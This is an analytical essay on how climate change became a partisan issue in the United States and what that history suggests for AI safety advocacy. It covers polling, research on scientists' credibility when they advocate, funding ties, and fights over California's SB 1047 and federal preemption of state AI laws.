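On 23 June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was more than natural variation. His testimony made front pages but did not divide the parties. John Chafee, a Republican senator, had already held hearings on the subject in 1986. Two months after Hansen spoke, George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, write that Republicans and Democrats were at first similarly interested and concerned.

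Organised opposition began in 1989, when oil, coal, car and electricity companies set up the Global Climate Coalition. That year the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published a sceptical report that was read in Bush's White House. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public’s Views*, describe a wider countermovement of conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians that formed around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The countermovement promoted a few dissenting scientists, and reporters who wanted to present both sides gave them far more attention than their evidence deserved. The environmental movement meanwhile put only moderate effort into the issue, perhaps because Gore had become vice president. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders turned against climate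 science itself.

Voters followed more slowly. McCright and Dunlap measured the shift using ten annual Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who said that the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2002 | 57 | 47 | 10 |
| 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
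| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |

Little of this showed in the national average, which was 54% in 2001 and 50% in 2010. After allowing for education, income, age, religion and other differences, McCright and Dunlap also found that party mattered more over time on all four questions they studied.

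Since then, most of the change has been among Democrats. Gallup reports that the share of Democrats who worry about climate change rose from an average of 49% between 2009 and 2016 to 69% since 2017. Among Republicans, the share fell from 15% to 11%, and reached a new low of 6% in the latest survey. Few Republicans were worried even in the earlier period, which began about 20 years after the industry's first campaign. The parties are about as far apart on policy. In March 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026). That gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

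In the Gallup data, the partisan gap was wider among people with college degrees, although scientists often hope that better information will close such gaps. Among Democrats, 79% of those with a degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood the subject very well were less likely to believe in warming than other Republicans (37% against 44%). McCright and Dunlap's explanation is that people who follow the news closely hear more from the politicians and commentators they already trust.

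### Party cues

Political scientists call these signals cues. Few voters can check a climate model, so they rely on what their own side's leaders say about it, and sometimes on what the other side's say. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news most closely were more doubtful about global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If distrust of scientists were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been the same for both subjects. Tesler concluded that political leaders had created much of the doubt about climate change.

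Most accounts blame Republican leaders and the fossil fuel industry for climate scepticism. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democrats contributed more than people assume. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and each quarter from 2001. They used software to count each party's messages in news coverage and compared the two series over time. Scepticism moved with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. The researchers also showed some of these messages to 3,000 Americans in an online experiment to test whether the messages could cause scepticism. They concluded that Republican voters had partly been reacting against Democrats who called for action.

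The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* introduces a later exchange in which Merkley and Stecula added that there is little evidence that the industry's misinformation reached the public directly. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, agreed that the usual story was too simple. But he thought the oil companies and think tanks had filled a gap with their arguments, and that a confident performer will usually beat a nervous scientist who adds caveats to everything.

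Democrats talk most about climate change when a treaty or bill is under discussion, which is also when companies spend the most on opposing it. Some of the effect that Merkley and Stecula found in their comparison over time may therefore be due to the companies. Their experiment helps with this problem because it shows the effect of a message on its own, but an online survey cannot establish how much such messages contributed to a change over two decades. The two explanations are also fairly compatible, since industry could supply Republican politicians with arguments while Gore's prominence gave Republican voters a reason to want them.

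A cue from a voter's own party does not always undo a partisan split. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported limits on emissions, and the sociologist Riley Dunlap, writing for Gallup, wondered whether he would change Republican minds. Over the following year, the share of Republicans who thought global warming had begun fell by about ten points. McCain had lost by then, and a Democratic president was asking Congress for a climate law.

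### The order of events

Scientists spoke first about both ozone and climate. Industry then organised against them, national party leaders took opposing sides, and finally voters divided along the same lines. A demand from scientists was not enough to divide the parties. Americans did not split by party over spray cans in 1974, and Bush was still competing for environmental votes in the autumn after Hansen's 1988 testimony, before industry had organised.

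The British case supports this reading. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister and former chemist, gave a major speech in 1988 that took the greenhouse effect seriously. Twenty years later Parliament passed the Climate Change Act with only a handful of votes against. British voters had heard the same scientific findings as Americans, but for a long time their party leaders did not tell them to disagree about climate change. The agreement has weakened since, and in 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the act.

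Scientists' engagement still contributed to the American split, because it gave politicians an issue to take sides on. But the cost of the remedy probably mattered more. The few chemical companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements themselves, while oil and coal companies had no such replacement to sell. Egan and Mullin point out that Republican voters were more likely to live and work in places that depended on carbon-intensive industries. The proposed solutions also involved taxes and regulation, which already divided Americans.

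Ozone also had an advantage that nobody can recreate, because the parties were less hostile to each other in the 1970s. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party patterns in concern about other environmental problems, so part of the climate gap came from the parties moving apart in general rather than from anything climate scientists did. A scientist who demanded a ban today, as Rowland did, might meet more partisan opposition.

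AI resembles climate more than ozone in most of these respects. The companies have no safe product they could profitably sell instead of the dangerous one, and the remedies involve regulation and treaties. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* draws the comparison and warns that a universal message is no protection. Climate had such a message, saving the planet for everyone's children, and became partisan anyway. The paper puts part of the blame on climate activists who took up every other progressive cause. That may have made matters worse, but the industry campaign and the Republican leaders' change of position on climate came in the early 1990s, before most of today's climate groups existed.

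AI differs from climate in one way that helps its critics. Oil and coal workers are concentrated in Republican areas, while the best-known AI companies are in and around San Francisco, where few Republicans would lose their jobs if a law slowed the industry down. New data centres are changing this a little, but many nearby residents oppose them.

### Biden's executive order

The main charge against AI safety advocates is that they tied their cause to the Democrats in 2023. On 30 October that year, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Advocates had been giving technical advice to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats. RAND, a research organisation by then led by Jason Matheny and partly funded by Open Philanthropy,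 had helped draft the order.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. One critic within the community concluded that the advocates had created lasting Republican opposition to an issue that had been fairly neutral. In the critic's view, their success with one administration was enough to cause this, even though they had made no partisan remarks.

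This fits what Merkley and Stecula found, since the policy itself became a cue from the other party. The order also covered civil rights, workers and privacy, so Republicans who disliked those parts could reject the whole order. But timing alone doesn't show that advocates caused the opposition. Some of Silicon Valley's richest investors had shifted their support to Trump by the summer of 2024, and Biden's AI policy was among their complaints. They would have lobbied against reporting rules no matter who had proposed them.

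Others in the community replied that Republicans were only weakly inclined to oppose whatever Biden had supported. They pointed out that Republicans in Congress were backing a bill in May 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Jason Green-Lowe, the former lobbyist, partly agreed with each side. He attributed the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden in public. But he said the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position.

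Events since then mostly support the weaker version. The Trump administration kept the government institute that tests advanced models, but removed "safety" from its name. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a review of security risks, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. Less than a year and a half after repealing Biden's reporting requirement, he was asking for something similar. Republican leaders still objected to compulsion, but they had not ruled out government review of models.

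Green-Lowe also argued that the order was not worth the political damage. A company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. Preventing that would have required a law, and he thought going around Congress made one harder to get. The critic he was debating had a higher opinion of the order, because it had made safety tests more prominent and a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them. The rules were not in force long enough for anyone to learn who was right.

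### Sponsors from both parties

Green-Lowe's remedy is for advocates to endorse a bill only if it has sponsors from both parties, and to support a policy by any other route only if some Republicans are willing to back it in public. If legislators say no, he thinks advocates have to accept the answer, however frightened they are of what will happen in the meantime. He also thought that advocacy to both parties was harmless, so fear of a partisan backlash was no excuse for doing nothing.

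Climate policy shows how easily executive orders can be reversed. Egan and Mullin recount that Barack Obama turned to executive action after a climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010, Trump overturned much of what Obama had done, and Biden began reversing Trump's decisions on his first day. A law passed by one party is only somewhat safer. In 2022 Democrats passed the most important climate law in American history without a Republican vote in either chamber, and Insurance Journal reports that many Biden-era policies on clean technology were quickly reversed in Trump's second term.

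Bipartisan sponsorship, however, has a poor record of preventing partisan sorting. In 2003 McCain and Joe Lieberman, then a Democrat, brought a bill to limit greenhouse gases to a vote in the Senate, where it lost by 55 to 43. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. When he ran for president three years later, he called it one of the dumbest things he had done. The Gallup gap widened throughout this period. Politicians who cross party lines can return to their party's position if crossing becomes politically damaging.

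The rule also gives either party a veto. In 2023 Congress was not close to passing any serious AI law, so advocates who followed Green-Lowe would probably have had no federal policy for those 15 months. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may think a weak order was better than none. The rule suits Congress better than states where one party has nearly all the power. California's Democrats can pass an AI law without a Republican sponsor, and waiting for one would let a small minority control the timetable.

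Green-Lowe's rule is most useful before a party has taken a position, when a Republican sponsor risks little. It would have been easiest to follow in 2023, when senators from both parties were holding meetings about AI together. The AI safety community also had the fewest people who knew any Republicans at that time.

### Voters and party leaders on AI

By the autumn of 2026, American voters had not split by party over AI as they had over climate. In the best recent survey, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC questioned 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties. Two other polls asked about regulation. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and Public Citizen's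 *AI Polling Memo* (2026) gives the results by party. In June 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal review process for new models. The last row of the table repeats Pew's climate figures for comparison.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88 | 79 | Public Citizen |
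| Support a formal review process for AI models | 76 | 64 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| The federal government should do more about climate change | 87 | 31 | Insurance Journal |

Other surveys have found broadly similar results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, with majorities in every group. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026), another AIPI report, found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured guardrails. AIPI has an interest in such results, but its figures are close to those of pollsters with no such interest.

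These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because the 22-point gap on the speed of AI is as wide as the gap on global warming was in 2005. The comparison is rough, since the questions differ, but climate opinion also looked moderate for years before it split. A voter can tell a pollster that rules are a good idea without giving anything up. Most people have not thought much about AI policy, and those people are the most likely to look to a party leader when a specific bill appears.

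Republican leaders are already further from their voters than the polls alone would suggest. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI plan, as saying that Republican voters are mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". The administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who objects to Trump's attempts to override state AI laws, tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights".

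Republicans outside Washington have been willing to resist the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In the climate debate of the 1990s, by contrast, Republican leaders shifted first and their voters followed.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI yet. In the September survey, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center sees a reward for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach. That reward is also a danger for AI safety, because if one party wins the public over on the issue, the other has a reason to oppose it.

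Sorting could also start with Democrats. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) reports that many congressional Democrats attacked the Trump administration's use of AI in government while still supporting lawful uses of the technology. It attributes such shifts more to political tactics than to ideology. At that time, Pew was finding that voters in the two parties were almost equally worried about AI. If Democrats come to see AI as the project of Trump and his allies in the industry, they may turn against it for the same reason that many Republicans turned against Gore. AI safety advocates would then gain millions of supporters in one party but could lose the other, even if they had said nothing themselves.

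The concerns a campaign emphasises can affect how likely AI risk is to become partisan. In the September survey, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Republicans cared more about competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. A campaign about human control therefore starts with support in both parties, while one about data centres' water and electricity use is more likely to sound like the climate debate. Endorsing a candidate, as *Nature* endorsed Biden in 2020, is a clearer party signal than either campaign.

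## Does speaking out cost scientists their credibility?

Scientists often stay out of politics because they fear that people will stop believing them. For a long time they had little evidence beyond anecdotes. Since 2014, researchers have tested the fear with experiments that compare people's trust in a scientist who takes a stand with their trust in one who takes a milder stand or none. Recommending a popular policy hardly reduces trust in a scientist. Getting arrested at a protest reduces it moderately, and backing a candidate can badly damage it among the other side's voters.

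Most people want scientists to speak out, at least in principle. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science, while only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate specific policies. Conservatives were less supportive. In an American survey cited by Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. But someone who approves of advocacy in general may still distrust a scientist who advocates something they dislike, so experiments are a better guide than these surveys to how advocacy affects credibility.

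### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. One of the team describes it in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted a recent interview. The post had six versions, which ranged from a plain statement that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for specific measures, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Participants found Wilson about as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he simply reported evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and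 the loss was slight.

A Facebook post is one of the mildest forms of public advocacy. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned that scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say or do anything without thinking about the consequences.

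Wilson's nuclear power proposal could have hurt his credibility because it was specific or because it was controversial. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations in *Controversy matters*. They showed 2,453 Americans part of a newspaper article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either only described the danger, or also proposed a law that few people would mind or one that many would resent. The flu expert lost 0.38 points on an eight-point scale for wanting compulsory yearly flu shots, but lost nothing for wanting signs about hand-washing in restaurants. Both were specific proposals for legislation, so specificity did not cause the loss.

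Controversy did not always hurt credibility either. The severe weather expert gained 0.26 points by proposing the more controversial law, and the climate expert neither gained nor lost. Beall, Myers and colleagues corrected errors in their data (*Correction*, 2019), but their conclusions stayed the same.

Mild advocacy can slightly increase a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text in which a professor described the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version. The others read a version in which the professor also said he had taken up his own tiles and urged everyone to do the same. Readers found the professor slightly more credible when he advocated, mainly because he seemed to care more, but they were no more likely to feel they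 should do something about their own gardens. Readers who worried little about climate change thought less of him when he advocated, which was a small sign of polarisation.

AI safety researchers have both uncontroversial and controversial proposals. Majorities in both American parties support a formal review of new models, so a researcher who recommends one is in a similar position to the expert who wanted hand-washing signs. Yudkowsky's treaty is much more controversial than a flu shot, since it would allow air strikes as a last resort.

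### Rallies and arrests

Thürmer and colleagues ran the first of two experiments on activism in July 2024, when 491 Americans read statements by two environmental scientists. One went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave interviews and wrote for the general public. Readers rated the activist's competence 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's 5.65. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both equally.

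The gap in competence ratings was 0.15 standard deviations, a difference few people would notice in everyday life. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.15 standard deviations moves a rating from the middle of a ranked list of 100 to about 44th from the bottom.

The rallies may not have caused even this small gap. The activist also told readers that the research was closely aligned with the activist's own politics, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". A scientist who went to rallies but kept politics out of the research might have lost less credibility.

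In the second experiment, in September 2025, 636 Americans read about a scientist who had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying gas or plastic goods. The comparison was with a scientist who taught and organised lectures. Readers' confidence in the scientist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10 for the activist and 8.15 for the lecturer. The activist was rated about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on expertise, honesty and goodwill. Trust in other scientists working on the same subject fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and readers became a little less willing to save energy or buy greener products. Thürmer and colleagues call the negative effects of activism small in their summary, but this experiment found medium-sized ones. Most readers still thought fairly well of the arrested scientist.

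*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. Some versions mentioned only ordinary citizens, while in others an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest. The scientist's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists in general. Nor did it measurably increase readers' opposition to drilling, their sympathy for the activists, or how much of a possible $100 prize they chose to donate to an environmental group.

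Dablander and colleagues could compare trust in a scientist who joined the protest only with trust in one who endorsed it, and both had taken sides. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who was not one, so they came closer to measuring how much credibility a researcher loses by becoming an activist. But their readers saw both scientists one after the other, which made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a newspaper. Activism probably does lower the individual scientist's credibility, but it has little or no effect on the credibility of the whole field.

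Protesters often have aims other than winning over the people who read about them. They may want to get on the news, recruit members or worry a company. Strangers' ratings of a scientist's competence don't measure those effects, so they can't show that protest is useless.

In April 2017, scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in Washington and some 600 other places, partly to show that science was not a partisan matter (Pew Research Center, 2017). The political scientist Matthew Motta wrote in Scientific American that he had surveyed 350 people shortly before and after the march. *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (Motta, 2018) found that liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, while opinions of scientific research hardly changed. The second round of the survey took place only two days after the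 march, so the change may have faded quickly.

Pew's *Americans divided on whether recent science protests will benefit scientists' causes* (2017) reports that 44% of Americans expected the marches to increase public support for science, 44% expected them to make no difference, and 7% expected them to do harm. Among Democrats, 61% expected more support, compared with 22% of Republicans. Each side may have been describing its own reaction. If so, a movement that judges its protests by asking its supporters will get too favourable an answer.

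### Parties and candidates

Scientists also reveal their politics on social media. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the posts of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. Of these academics, 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. The table shows how much lower these academics scored than politically neutral ones.

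| Academic's posts | Credibility (% lower) | Public's willingness to read their opinions (% lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39 | 42 |
| Moderately Republican | 9 | 8 |
| Moderately Democratic | 7 | 4.5 |
| Strongly Democratic | 11 | 10.7 |

Alabrese and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people. Republican academics lost more credibility because Democrats marked them down heavily, while treating Democratic academics about as well as neutral ones. Republicans generally liked moderate Republican academics but had less confidence in strong partisans, including Republican ones.

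Researchers who keep quiet about their party can still lose credibility. In another test, economists who shared research on a politically charged subject lost credibility with Republicans when the findings were unwelcome to Republicans, even if the economists gave no other sign of their politics. However, 128 scientists in a separate survey expected a larger penalty for political posts than the public imposed.

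The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023), which studied the effects of *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsing Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and told half of them about the endorsement. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the two groups, excluding people who preferred neither Biden nor Trump.

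Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.85 standard deviations lower and its impartiality 0.63 lower. A drop of 0.85 would move a rating from the middle of the line of 100 to about 20th from the bottom. Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading fast. Among Trump supporters who had not heard of the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. Learning of the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations).

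*Nature* gained little in return. Biden supporters trusted it only slightly more, and hardly anyone changed their mind about which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using science.

The loss of trust was largest among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone. This suggests they learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it. If so, a group without a political reputation has the most to lose from its first endorsement. AI safety researchers therefore have reason to be careful, since most voters don't yet connect them with a party.

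Zhang's experiment shows what happens when people learn of an endorsement, but many voters never heard about this one. Zhang also questioned people only once, so nobody knows how long the distrust lasted. And the effect on trust in scientists in general may depend on *Nature*'s fame, so a little-known laboratory that endorsed a candidate might damage only its own credibility.

### Controversy, disruption and party

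Being specific is fairly safe. The scientist in Kotcher's study could name the power plants he wanted to regulate without losing trust, and the one in Beall's could ask for a new law. They lost trust when the measure was unpopular or forced people to do something they disliked. A community can therefore recommend an exact policy, which legislators need anyway, if it chooses the policy carefully.

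Scientists lose more credibility for disruptive protest than for attending rallies. Thürmer and colleagues found that the loss from being arrested was several times as large, but this ratio is rough because their two experiments used different comparisons.

Siding with a political party damages credibility most, and nearly all of the damage is among one party's supporters. A journal that gains a little trust among Democrats and loses a lot among Republicans may look only slightly worse off on average, but it has lost the trust of the people it needs if a bill requires Republican votes. Activism has a similar problem. In the second experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, people who described themselves as activists trusted the arrested scientist's findings nearly as much as the lecturer's (8.10 against 8.88 out of 10). Among everyone else, whom a campaign most needs to persuade, trust was 7.79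 for the lecturer's findings and 5.98 for the arrested scientist's.

One response is to have researchers testify while other people march and endorse candidates. This should give the researchers some protection. But distrust can spread from one scientist to a whole field, and in AI safety the same donors often pay for both kinds of work. A voter who dislikes a candidate those donors support might distrust the researchers too, even if they stayed out of the campaign. None of these experiments tested what happens when a scientist's funder also gives money to a super PAC.

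### What the experiments leave out

Most of this research concerns climate change or health, and most of it is American. Republicans and Democrats had been divided over climate for years before researchers asked them to rate Dr Wilson. They are much closer on AI, so an AI researcher who recommends a policy today may lose less credibility than a climate scientist would. That loss could grow if the parties divide over AI.

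Most research on AI has been about other kinds of trust. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concerns about AI were related to their general trust in science. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how trust in AI companies and the government relates to support for slowing AI down. Neither study tested how people react to an AI researcher who campaigns for a law. Researchers could easily run such a test by taking Kotcher's six posts and replacing carbon dioxide with AI, and nuclear power with a ban on training larger models.

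The experiments also measure reactions to one message, usually within minutes, but political campaigns repeat their messages for years. With repetition, people may get used to a scientist who advocates, or come to see the scientist as just another lobbyist.

Legislators also differ from ordinary readers because they can question a witness, ask their staff to check the answers and invite the witness back if the advice proves useful. A senator who doubts a scientist's neutrality may still listen if thousands of constituents agree with the scientist. Senators took physics lessons from the scientists who defeated the May-Johnson bill in 1945, even though those scientists were openly campaigning against it.

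Scientists also need the trust of other scientists. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 people who worked on climate science or its communication in the United States and Britain. Some worried more about their colleagues, who review their papers and influence their careers, than about the public. They feared that even a suspicion of bias could ruin a scientist's research. Others thought they had a duty to warn people and to correct those who misused their findings. Public opinion surveys don't measure this professional harm, which may be greatest for young researchers without permanent jobs.

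None of these experiments tests timing, which is the most important gap for a community deciding when to enter politics. Nobody has compared a scientist who started campaigning before there was clear evidence of harm with one who waited for it, so the results cannot show whether AI safety researchers should have spoken out in 2016 or 2023. The results do weaken one argument for waiting, which is that scientists have limited credibility and use some of it up whenever they recommend a policy. In most of the tests of ordinary advocacy, scientists lost no measurable credibility.

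### Failed predictions

A scientist can lose credibility by being wrong, even without entering politics. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, so people can still cite the episode to dismiss new warnings.

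Holding back GPT-2 may have been sensible, as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 was, even though no epidemic followed. But most people cannot easily tell a reasonable precaution from a false alarm. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster by a certain date is not proved wrong if nothing happens, but a newspaper may well have reported the forecast without the 10%. Critics of nuclear winter exploited a similar confusion when later models predicted milder cooling.

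Starting early raises the risk of a failed forecast, because the community has more years in which to be wrong. A predicted date that passes without the event can embarrass a scientist's own supporters, whereas advocating an unpopular policy mostly annoys people who disagree with it. Campaigners can reduce the risk by arguing for measures that make sense under several forecasts, such as incident reporting. Refusing to give any dates would be safer still, but legislators will want to know how soon they have to act.

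### Money from AI companies

People also judge scientists by who pays them. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which the public trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom it saw as more interested in personal gain. They also cite a well-established finding that people trust speakers less if they think the speakers have something to gain, and may trust speakers more if they seem to be acting against their own interests.

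Speaking out could damage scientists' credibility because the public doubts their motives more than their knowledge. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, divided 927 Americans into five groups by how they saw scientists. The groups ranged from enthusiasts to people who felt estranged from science, and all five rated scientists' competence higher than their integrity and goodwill.

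AI safety researchers have unusually close ties to the industry they want to regulate. Many work for AI companies, and Anthropic has helped pay for the campaign for regulation. A company employee's call for strict rules may seem to go against the employer's interests, which should make it more convincing. But critics can reply that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. Hinton made himself less open to such criticism when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

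Researchers who stay out of politics but take company money can still be accused of a conflict of interest, and the accusation may do more damage if a journalist discovers the funding before they disclose it. Cologna and colleagues advise scientists who want more trust to be more open about their funding, among other things. That is good advice for AI safety groups, although disclosure does not make anyone independent. Even the community's main funder had a link to the industry through Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board. An organisation that wants to testify about AI companies without facing questions about its funding would have to turn down some of the largest donors in its field, leaving it less money for staff.

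## What the late start cost AI safety

The late start harmed the AI safety community only if an earlier one would have changed the outcome. Experiments on scientists' credibility cannot show whether it would have, but American politicians have made enough decisions about AI since 2024 to examine them one at a time. Safety advocates lost the first big fight, over a California bill. They were on the winning side of the next one, though other groups did most of the work, and then got two state laws weaker than they had wanted.

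### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public.

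The advocates had more support than their short time in politics would suggest. Three groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and a progressive group called Economic Security Project Action. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it by about three to one in August.

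Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Their best argument was that a developer who let anyone download and alter a model might have to answer for what strangers did with it. Wiener had amended the bill to limit this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model responsible for the new version. Opponents also warned that companies would leave the state, but the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices.

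Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a law based on size and cost could give the public false confidence. Taken literally, this was a reason to pass a broader bill, which the companies would have disliked even more.

By then only Governor Newsom's decision mattered, and an earlier start might have helped most at this stage. Advocates who had known his staff for years could have learned his objections in time to amend the bill, and someone who knew Pelosi's office might have persuaded her to stay neutral. But Newsom had known the technology companies for much longer, many people expected him to run for president, and no AI system had yet caused a disaster. An earlier start could well have made the veto less likely, but it is hard to say whether it would have prevented it.

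Some people in the community concluded that moderation had gained them nothing, because the companies had fought even a fairly light bill. But that bill passed both chambers, and a stricter one might have died in committee.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republican leaders and much of the technology industry supported the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. With more lobbyists, the ban's opponents might have told her about it before the vote.

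Their failure in the House did not matter in the end, because the Senate removed the ban in July. Safety groups had argued against it, but most of its other opponents, including 40 state attorneys general, had different reasons. Republican leaders nearly split this coalition when Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses, but she then changed her mind.

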